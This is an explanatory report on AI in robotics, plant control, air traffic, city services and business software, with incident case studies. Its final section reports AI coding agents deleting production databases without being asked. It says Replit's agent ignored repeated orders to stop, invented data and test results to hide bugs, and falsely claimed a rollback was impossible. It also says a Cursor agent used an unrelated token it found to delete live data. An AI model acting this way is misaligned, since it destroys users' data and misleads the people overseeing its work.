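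The standard now lists three ways for people and robots to share a space: speed and separation monitoring, force limiting, and hand guiding, in which the worker steers the robot directly. The earlier edition also listed a monitored stop, in which the robot stands still under power while a person is nearby. The new edition treats this stop as a safety function that supports the other three. A new annex to part 1 sets out how to check each requirement by inspection, measurement or practical test. OSHA's manual still refers to the 2012 US standard, so a factory that relies on the manual alone will miss these changes.

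### Robots that fall when they lose power

A fixed robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints. A category 0 stop cuts its power immediately, which may make it fall on the person who pressed the button. A 1.75-metre humanoid could hit anyone within about that distance, or further away if it is carrying something.

Sitting down or kneeling first would be safer, but this takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software. The balance software then becomes part of the emergency stop, so engineers have to show that it will work after a fault. They also have to plan for it to fail, such as by keeping people out of the area where the robot could fall.

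BSI explains that existing standards do not cover these risks. ISO 10218 does not address the hazards of a robot moving around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively. ISO is now preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots that balance actively, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means. Work began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that is taking part in the work. The text is a committee draft, so its requirements could still change.

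Research has concentrated on questions other than injury records and plant trials. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Fewer examined standards, which lagged behind the technology.

### Why AI vision usually sits outside the safety layer

Cameras can be part of a robot's safety system, and OSHA lists safety vision systems alongside light curtains and scanners. A laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters a set zone, whether it is a person or a pallet. But a learned model has to recognize the person in the image, and may miss someone who is crouching, partly hidden or wearing unfamiliar clothing. Like any accuracy score, the model's score on test images doesn't measure its rate of dangerous failures.

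Usually, the AI decides what the robot picks up and how it moves, but a scanner or force limit can stop the robot regardless of what the AI decides. The AI can also slow the robot when it recognises someone outside the scanner's zone. If the AI misses that person, the scanner can still stop the robot when they enter the zone.

Delay is another problem. If image processing added 0.3 seconds in the earlier example, the distance between the worker and robot would shrink by almost 2.1 metres instead of 1.3. The factory would have to leave more space or run the robot more slowly, which could cancel the benefit of a smarter camera.

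Some firms now want AI to do more to protect people. In September 2026, the US company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot that it says can work near people without physical barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that, according to the company, AI and new sensors detect people nearby, and software-based safety control then makes the robot stop or sit if necessary to avoid a collision. These are the company's claims, not results from an independent test.

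Agility also reports more than 65,000 hours of operation at customers' sites. But earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how the robot behaves around people. Even if the robots had worked among people for all those hours without a dangerous failure, that would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that dangerous failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. That is not enough even for safety integrity level 1.

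Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, is less confident. He told Robotics & Automation News in *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that being clever on average does not make a machine safe in the worst case. Agility's commercial argument is that factories can't put walls around every robot. Working without walls removes a safeguard, which requires much stronger evidence than adding AI to existing guards.

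### Trials of AI in plant control

Plant trials have given AI direct control of pumps, valves and cooling equipment, usually with conventional controls ready to take over. Google began with its own data centres, where in 2016 an AI recommended cooling settings to operators. Google DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) explains that operators found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the company let the AI apply the settings itself.

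Google's AI read thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted which settings would use the least energy. It discarded low-confidence actions. Software in the cloud checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the site's ordinary control rules would take over. Within months, Google reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent.

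*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the method at two commercial sites run with equipment from Trane, which makes building controls. Energy savings were about 9 and 13 per cent over roughly three months. The AI had to keep both its actions and the resulting conditions, such as water temperatures, within limits. It alternated with Trane's conventional controller, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the previous year, when the weather and the number of people in the building might have been different. The conventional controller was also the fallback, so running it regularly gave staff recent evidence that it worked.

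In early 2022, AI software from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran part of a JSR chemical plant for 35 days. It controlled valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Conventional controllers could not manage this part of the process, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. Yokogawa and JSR reported that the AI kept the liquid at a suitable level and the product within specification despite rain, snow and sudden temperature changes.

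The main limit on the AI, which was trained on a simulator, was that it ran only one section of the plant. Operators could still work the valves themselves if needed. They had recent practice at this in 2022, but will have less the longer the AI stays in charge. ENEOS Materials, which by then owned the plant, formally adopted the system in 2023 after about a year of use. Yokogawa reported that the plant used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control.

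Newer projects use several AI controllers together. In November 2025, Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco announced that a group of AI controllers was running the removal of acidic gases at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies claimed that this cut the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, by 10 to 15 per cent and reduced manual intervention. The fallback is harder to plan here than at a single column because the other controllers may react if an operator switches one off. Staff therefore need to know whether to switch them off one at a time or all together.

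### Failures and the cost of supervision

The developers or their partners ran all these trials and chose what to publish. Energy use and product quality are easy to measure and help sell the system. A prospective buyer also needs to know how often operators took back control, why, how long it took, and whether the AI had caused the problem. For example, a plant that stayed in AI mode 99 per cent of the time might have had one long planned outage or dozens of sudden handovers.

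Short trials are also unlikely to include rare faults. If a serious fault occurs at random about once a year, there is only a 9 per cent chance of one occurring during a 35-day trial. The year of operation that followed at the Japanese plant is therefore more reassuring than the original test, although results from one plant can't show how the controller would behave elsewhere. Companies seldom announce the trials they abandon, so the published savings are probably higher than a typical buyer would get.

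Supervising an AI can use up much of the money it saves. Suppose a site spends $1 million a year on energy and the AI cuts that by 10 per cent, saving $100,000. If an engineer costing $80 an hour spends two hours every day checking the AI, supervision costs $58,400 a year and leaves $41,600 to cover the software, retraining and practice at manual control. During a trial, the developer's specialists may do this checking for free. After they leave, the plant has to pay for the work or do less of it.

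A more useful trial would alternate the AI with the old controller, as the 2022 trial did, but run for a full year to cover seasonal changes in weather. Its published results would include every handover and the hours that the plant's staff and the developer's engineers spent on supervision.

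## Incident reports from city services and transport

News of an incident appears within hours, but the explanation may change for weeks. The first accounts come from officials, companies and unnamed insiders, usually before anyone has found the cause. These accounts are less reliable than a full investigation, but they cover systems too new to have been fully investigated, including some that contain AI.

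### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

At about 15:30 Eastern time on 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country because radar and radio signals had become unreliable. Flights resumed at 20:15. The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Three days before the halt, the FAA had extended an AI planning system called SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude. Reporters and politicians asked whether the AI was responsible because of the timing.

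| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 September | The FAA began using SMART around Washington |
| 13 October | House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine SMART |
| 21 October | Technicians tried to install a new router at El Dorado, Arkansas, and failed |
| 10 November | The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en-route centres |
| 13 November, afternoon | Technicians installed the El Dorado router; a flood of messages followed, and the FAA halted departures |
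| 13 November, evening | Flights resumed, and the Transportation Secretary ruled out SMART |
| 30 November | The network contractor blamed two incompatible types of router |
| 1 December | The head of the FAA blamed a bad installation on a flawed fibre line |

### How SMART's advice reaches a controller

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The startup Air Space Intelligence built it and has a 12-year contract worth $875 million. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty, to predict where air traffic will become congested.

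SMART works in advisory mode. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), specialists at a single site near Washington analyse the data and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers around the country. The controllers consider the recommendations and still direct the aircraft. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

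This chain gives people several chances to stop a bad recommendation, but those chances aren't independent. A controller who receives a rerouting request from the command centre may reasonably assume that the specialists have already checked it, while the specialists may assume that the controller will refuse anything unsuitable. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk in hiring, where two overseers could each leave the work to the other. The central team also advises the whole country, so its mistakes could reach many controllers at once.

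The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, fewer than four a day, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Even if none of these reroutes had caused a problem, one could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that problems affect fewer than about one in 60. The published figures cover savings but not how many recommendations people rejected or why, which an overseer would also want to know. Some members of Congress had understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the expansion came after 50 days.

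### Why officials ruled SMART out

On the evening of the failure, Duffy said there was "no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened." Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* that SMART gives recommendations but has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more careful, saying that investigators had found no evidence of AI interference but were still looking. Air Space Intelligence also denied that SMART, its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the failure.

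Nobody had identified the root cause at that point, so Duffy's argument depended on the design of the system. If an AI can't send anything to the radar and radio systems, it can't corrupt them directly. That argument is strong if the list of connections is complete, but it is weaker against indirect effects. A program that only reads data can still add load to the network that supplies it, and this network failed because it was overloaded.

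The repair provided better evidence because it tested the explanation directly. The FAA and its network contractor, L3Harris, traced the flood to the El Dorado radio site and a radar station in Amarillo, Texas. The network became stable when L3Harris blocked both, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*. This result and the later findings about the El Dorado router make it very unlikely that SMART contributed.

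However, the officials and the vendor who cleared SMART had an interest in doing so. Duffy had unveiled it in September with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, and Air Space Intelligence had a contract at stake. At least on the first evening, outsiders had to take their word that there was no connection.

### What failed in the network

The routers involved help carry radio signals between FAA facilities and the antennas that reach aircraft. Bedford told Congress on 1 December that technicians had failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October. When they came back on 13 November, the router again had trouble joining the network, because of a problem in the fibre-optic line. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), Bedford said a technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which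 flooded the network with messages.

The flood reached 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. It destabilised radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 en-route centres, sometimes on both the main and the backup lines. This was a common-cause failure, since a backup line offers little protection against a flood that can reach it too.

The parties still disagree about the cause. On the day, unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). L3Harris (2026) later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It has asked the manufacturer of one of the routers to modify the software. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that the equipment maker HPE replied that its device had worked "exactly as it was configured",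 and that it did not make the router whose software L3Harris wants modified.

These accounts could all be partly true, since a router might be incompatible with an older one but cause no trouble until someone forces it onto a faulty line. But each party stresses the part that reflects best on itself. L3Harris describes a hidden flaw in the equipment, and Bedford describes a bad installation. The FAA initially blamed the instability on its old network, not on its modernisation work. The old equipment was fragile, but the trigger was a new router that technicians were installing as part of an upgrade. After the failure, Duffy nearly doubled the department's funding request for the FAA to $50 billion, which gave the government a reason to emphasise the network's age.

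### What controllers and technicians could do

Controllers could see that radar and radio signals were cutting in and out, but they couldn't repair the network. They still had some frequencies and radar feeds. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, so switching everything off would have been disastrous. Halting departures kept more aircraft out of the air while controllers guided those already flying, all of which landed safely. The FAA had a workable safe state because it could stop new flights while still guiding existing ones.

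The technicians had the best chance to prevent the failure, because an attempt three weeks earlier had failed and the router again would not configure properly. A rule could have required them to find out why the first attempt failed before they tried again, and to remove the router if the second attempt went wrong. The same rule would suit an AI update that fails its installation checks.

Afterwards the FAA turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and on about 60 similar ones. It also paused new installations of Juniper Networks routers, according to CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026). MPR News reports that another router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned. Installing equipment in stages protects a network only if someone checks how the first installations behave before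 approving more.

### Records that clear or implicate an AI

Duffy ruled out SMART within hours, but Bedford did not explain the cause in detail until 18 days later. For most of that time, the public knew little about what had happened beyond officials' belief that SMART was not the cause. Four kinds of record would let an operator explain an incident sooner.

| Record | What it helps to establish | What emerged about 13 November |
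|---|---|---|
| Every connection between the AI and other systems, including read-only ones | Whether the AI could have affected them directly or added to their load | Duffy said SMART had no link to STARS or ERAM |
| All recent changes, with dates | Which changes could have triggered the fault | SMART's expansion, and new routers in Texas and Arkansas |
| Network traffic by source | Where the flood began | Amarillo and El Dorado |
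| The AI's recommendations and what people did with them | Whether anyone acted on bad advice | The FAA had given a total of 180 rerouted flights since September |

An operator should prepare the first record before an incident, because a list that staff compile during an emergency is likely to miss something. The AI vendor shouldn't be the only party holding the fourth record, since it would then control the evidence about its own product.

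Timing alone is poor evidence that an AI update caused an outage. If an operator makes one major change to its AI every month, about 36 days of the year fall within three days after a change, so an unrelated outage has roughly a one in ten chance of looking suspicious. Such coincidences will be common across many operators. But updates will cause some of the outages that follow them, and an operator without records can't tell which ones.

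### The request for an audit

SMART did not cause the 13 November incident, but that does not settle whether the FAA introduced it properly. In a letter of 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They wrote that front-line safety staff apparently had "little to no input into SMART's development" and had received limited training and information. They also worried that the AI could interfere with controllers' decisions or generate false safety-critical information.

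*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) describes a second letter, sent on 24 November, in which 24 House Democrats asked for the data used to validate SMART and for the safeguards that would keep air traffic control running if it failed. They also raised reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

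The letters come from the opposition party and contain allegations that an audit could confirm or refute, but the questions in them are good. Some lawmakers had also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation that their local managers have accepted, and whether the FAA records such overrides. If controllers can't override these recommendations, or if nobody records overrides, the last person in SMART's chain has less influence than the official description suggests.

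### The hotel pool at Brühl

On the same Friday, a fault in an automatic dosing system put far too much chlorine into a pool at the Phantasialand theme park's Hotel Ling Bao in Brühl, near Cologne. No report has suggested that AI was involved, and ordinary equipment can dose a pool without it.

*Last week's Microsoft Outlook outage turned a hotel pool fault* (Sharma, 2026) describes an incident at a hotel pool, based on reporting by the German broadcaster WDR. The pool's monitoring system detected the fault and emailed a warning, but Microsoft's email services had been failing around the world since the previous day, and the message never reached staff. Nobody knew anything was wrong until guests began to have trouble breathing. Emergency services assessed fifteen people, most of them for irritated airways. Four went to hospital, and one stayed for observation. Firefighters closed the pool,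 which reopened after a change of water.

The sensor and the alarm logic worked. The weak part was the delivery of the warning, which depended on a cloud service unrelated to swimming pools. The staff lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. They could presumably have switched off the dosing and cleared the pool if they had known about the problem.

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio lost their alarms without knowing it. The hotel's staff had a better chance of finding out, because the global email failure was in the news and probably obvious to anyone at a desk, but somebody still had to remember that the pool alarm used email. With a short list of everything that depends on the email service, kept where they could read it without email, staff would have known to test the water by hand until the service returned.

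Several cheap changes would make the warning more reliable. The hotel could add a siren beside the pool, or also send the alarm by text message, as long as the text didn't go through the same cloud service. Regular test signals could reveal a broken channel, as in Ohio. The best change would be a safety function that stops the dosing pump when the chlorine reading crosses a limit. Either the hotel had no such function or it did not prevent this overdose; Sharma mentions only the emailed alarm.

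A dosing fault during an email outage is very unlikely at any one hotel, but likely somewhere among thousands of them. Suppose 10,000 pools send their alarms through the same email service, and each has a serious dosing fault once every five years. That makes about 2,000 faults a year, or between five and six a day, so a one-day outage would block about five real alarms. AI monitoring products that send alerts through a shared cloud service would have the same weakness, because an outage would stop the alerts at every customer's site at once.

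Phantasialand's explanation for the lost warning fits the timing of the Microsoft outage, but Phantasialand has an interest in blaming Microsoft rather than its own arrangements. The explanation also does not account for the dosing fault. In a preliminary account, Microsoft traced the outage to a problem from an earlier network capacity upgrade that surfaced after a recent change, and said it was unrelated to "cyber or AI / agents". Two organisations therefore had to deny within days of each other that AI had caused a major failure, and operators will probably be asked whether AI was responsible after every large outage.

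### Robotaxis in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic signals across a large part of the city. Waymo's robotaxis, which depend heavily on learned models, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes, adding to the congestion.

Waymo explained within days that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it has understood the situation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the power cut also caused a spike in these requests. The requests piled up, and some cars waited where they were for an answer. The workload condition failed here as expected from the delivery robot example, because one disturbance affected many cars at once and their requests formed a queue.

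The remote workers could only answer some of the cars' requests at once. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park. It could have done so earlier if it had monitored the queue of requests and decided in advance how long the queue could get before it paused service. People stuck behind a stationary car had even less influence because they couldn't answer its request.

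Waymo attributed the confirmation requests to caution during its early deployment and said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. In effect, the company decided that its cars were asking for human confirmation too often. Having a person check every doubtful junction adds some safety while the queue of requests is short, but as the queue grows, a waiting car becomes a hazard and may block a fire engine.

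The change is probably right, but the 7,000 crossings are limited evidence that cars can manage without confirmation. People helped with some of them, so the total does not measure the cars' own judgement. Even 7,000 error-free crossings by the cars alone would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that errors occur less than about once in 2,300 crossings. Waymo's initial account gave the number of crossings but not the number of requests or the longest wait. A city would need those figures to judge whether the remote team was large enough.

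### The stoppage in Wuhan

At the end of March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic across Wuhan, China, some with passengers inside. Police said around a hundred cars were affected and that the preliminary cause was a system failure. That could mean a fault in the driving software, a central server or the mobile network, so the police account does not establish that AI caused the stoppage.

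In San Francisco, the cars were waiting for remote workers who were busy, so a larger team or fewer requests from the cars would have helped. If a central system fails, remote workers may lose contact with every car at once, and hiring more of them would not help. Each car would then need to reach a safe place using only its own equipment. Stopping at once is simple to program and often safe on a quiet street, but on a fast road a stationary car may be in more danger than a moving one.

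Both stoppages became public quickly because they happened in front of other drivers, many of whom had phones. Finding out why the cars had stopped, however, required the company's logs. A city that licenses robotaxis could ask for those logs after any stoppage that affects more than a few cars, along with the times when staff first noticed the problem and when the last car moved.

### Few public failures in signals, water and power

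Operators and investigators have publicly traced few serious failures to AI in traffic signals, waterworks or power grids. Hacking attacks on water systems have received more attention, but they are a separate problem. The closest evidence on signals comes from Boston, which reversed AI-suggested timings at about a third of locations. The timings it reversed were disappointing rather than dangerous, and people know about them because the city reviews and discusses the programme.

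The shortage of reports has several possible explanations, with very different implications. AI may rarely fail in these services, or may seldom control anything important. Operators and safety functions may catch its mistakes before they do harm, in which case oversight is working. Or failures may cause harm that nobody connects with the AI. If a drifting model uses 5 per cent more coagulant than necessary, the waterworks pays a slightly larger bill. Drivers may blame the traffic when a signal plan adds 20 seconds to every journey. A utility that does find the cause may prefer to settle the matter privately with its vendor.

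A lack of reported failures is weaker evidence of safety when fewer failures become public. Suppose 43 waterworks, the number K-water's system has reached, run an AI for a year and no serious failure becomes public. If every serious failure would become public, the true rate is probably below 0.07 per plant per year, or one failure per plant in about 14 years. If only one in ten would become public, the true rate could be as high as 0.7 per plant per year, or about 30 failures a year across the 43 plants. (Both limits have 95 per cent confidence and assume that failures are independent.) Only better knowledge of who reports what could distinguish the two cases.

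A lack of reported accidents doesn't prove that AI in a waterworks is safe or that utilities are concealing accidents. Supporters and opponents of installing it could ask utilities that already use such systems how often staff took back control, how often a safety function had to act, and how many of those events the AI caused. A utility also needs these figures to know its own failure rate.

Publicly reported incidents are also a biased sample. They tend to be sudden and visible, and to affect many people at once. Slow drift in a dosing model has none of these traits, so it would be underrepresented even if it were the most common way for embedded AI to fail.

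## Incident reports from business software and IT operations

In two well-documented cases, the vendor confirmed that an AI agent had destroyed business data. In both, the agent had permission to delete the data, but nobody had asked it to.

### How an agent acts in a business

Companies connect agents to customer records, databases, support tickets, code repositories and financial software, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). The table uses the invented example of an agent that orders supplies to show what an agent needs to act in such a system.

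| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Identifies the agent to another program and carries its permissions | A token for the purchasing system |
| Tool | Turns the model's output into a command | "Create order" or "cancel order" |
| Approval | Holds a command until a person or a fixed rule accepts it | A manager confirms orders above $5,000 |
| Reach | Determines what a command changes, directly or through other systems | The supplier's order book, the warehouse and the company's accounts |

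A token is a string of characters that works like a password for programs. When the agent sends a command, the purchasing system checks that the token is valid and permits that command. The system has no access to the instructions the company gave the agent. An instruction such as "never cancel an order without asking" makes the agent less likely to cancel one, but the agent can't use a token to cancel an order if the token doesn't permit cancellations.

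Access tokens often permit far more than the task requires. A company may also let the agent use an employee's own login, which gives the agent all of that employee's permissions and makes it hard to tell from the logs which of them took an action.

Approval requirements work best when agents rarely have to ask. In slides for a 2025 USENIX conference, the engineer Papapanagiotou proposed that agents investigating faults have read-only access by default. To change anything, an agent would have to supply a preview, a reason and a link to a support ticket, and a person would have to confirm. An agent could then search a hundred log files without interrupting anyone and ask for approval once, when it was ready to restart a server.

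### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. After about nine days, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held its live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Heise's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* reports that the records were real but the app was a demo, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

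Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code. He said he gave the instruction eleven times in capital letters, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025).

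The agent's own messages are much weaker evidence. One attributed the deletion to panic at seeing empty search results, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation like this without any record of what led to the command. Lemkin, who was relying on the agent both to do the work and to update him on its progress, also reported that it had been inventing data and test results to cover up bugs.

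The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He posted about the deletion on 18 July, and by the next day he had tried the rollback anyway and it had worked. SFist (2025) reports that Replit attributed the false statement to "hallucination", the usual term for a confident but made-up output. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would undo. Lemkin told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a claim. With a short recovery procedure, written and tested by people, he would not have needed to ask the agent.

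Replit used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised, so a command the agent ran during development destroyed live records. With separate databases, the same command would have destroyed only test data, however badly the agent followed its instructions.

Replit now provides that separation. According to its documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to production when the user publishes a new version of the app. If the agent has removed a column of customer addresses, publishing can remove the live addresses too. Replit flags such changes, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval, so the protection then depends on whether the user reads the warning.

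### The nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how it happened. The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the system, when a credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that stores a database. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let the agent delete volumes at Railway, which hosted the database. The volume the agent deleted contained the live data.

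Crane blames both vendors, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and PocketOS had added its own written safety rules. Railway accepted a single command without requiring confirmation. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that other software has to enforce the limits.

Railway describes the same sequence of events but disagrees with Crane about the token. Crane says Railway had no narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that it did. PocketOS had the broadest kind, which covers a whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. Some Railway users thought PocketOS shared the blame. One wrote in a forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, that customers would be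 fine if they didn't leave such a token in a random file.

Crane and Railway also gave different accounts of the backups, partly because Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data.

| Copy of the data | Crane, about 30 hours after the deletion | Railway, after the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Backups attached to the volume | Deleted along with it | Looked unavailable to the customer because of the way the deletion spread |
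| A three-month-old backup | Restored, but with three months of bookings missing | Not discussed |
| Off-site disaster backup | Unknown; Railway couldn't say whether recovery was possible | Kept for every customer, whether or not they set up backups |

Railway recovered the database in full, according to Abdelwahab. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Railway used a snapshot, according to a later reply on its forum in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The deletion removed every recent copy that PocketOS could see, but not the one Railway held elsewhere, so the frequent claim that the agent permanently destroyed PocketOS's backups is wrong.

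The recovery came too late for Saturday morning, when the rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. This manual fallback worked only because other companies' systems held traces of the same bookings.

The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for even a person watching the screen to stop it. The most useful single safeguard would have been a delay before permanent deletion. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions made by programs took effect at once. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the deletion. Railway has since extended the delay to deletions made by programs.

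A narrower token would have been less certain to help. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's account, workspace and project tokens cover different areas but allow the same actions within them. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live service's domains, even one limited to that project might have permitted the deletion, so PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

The delay also protects only against the deletion of a whole volume, so an agent could still delete the tables inside it. In the forum thread, a customer who had accidentally deleted data that way asked for the same recovery as PocketOS and learned that the two cases were "very different scenarios".

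### The dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending stopped working in one region. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had been involved. Amazon disputed the report, and the two still disagree about the cause.

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer, and nobody else had to approve the change. Employees also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee called both outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

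Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

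Much of this dispute is over the word "cause". Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro made the change. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but the agent chose to carry it out. As Amazon says, an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but Amazon hasn't published enough about the original fault for outsiders to judge whether an engineer would have chosen to delete a live system to fix a problem in it. Amazon also describes the interruption as "brief", which is hard to reconcile with 13 hours, and its reply gives no other duration.

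According to Amazon, the correct access role would have prevented the deletion, because neither the engineer nor the agent would have had permission to carry it out. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to production systems. This review would probably have helped too, since a proposal to delete a live environment is easy to question, but unlike the role, it depends on the reviewer paying attention.

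The dispute also shows that an incident list can record a cause as established when the evidence leaves it open. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the event as a malfunction of an AI system. The entry mentions Amazon's denial, but a researcher who counted entries would record a confirmed AI failure. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-written.

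### Hurried patches in November 2026

AI can also contribute to outages indirectly. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages within days of each other, and an internal network for classified information at the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed. Several officials blamed patches, the software updates that close security flaws. AI models had been finding flaws much faster than before, and companies were rushing to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

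The Washington Sun published the first detailed account. Three sources said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that AI-driven patches were behind the outages, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a congressional official told the paper that organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for". *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the bank outages and the NSA's to botched patches.

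Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated two of the claims unproven and one misleading, because the sources were anonymous and the official explanations differed. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks. Officials said the NSA failure was not a cyberattack, but Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026) found that they had given no cause.

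The patch explanation gained support six days later, at least for one bank. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed the recent glitches to real-time patching in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). The bank had already hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. JPMorgan's statement doesn't rule out a patch, since a patch can introduce a bug. The evidence for the NSA is still second-hand.

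Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, calls the outages a "failure of implementation". An AI can find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else will break when someone fixes it. Shah told Forlini that the person who approves the patch sees a recommendation, "not the systems it touches". In Sterz and colleagues' terms, that person has the power to refuse but lacks epistemic access. Jeff Collins of the technology company WanAware similarly argues that machines now find flaws faster than people can test and deploy the fixes.

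Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts that staff don't always have time to test every update, but he sees the outages as part of a necessary phase of repair. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse.

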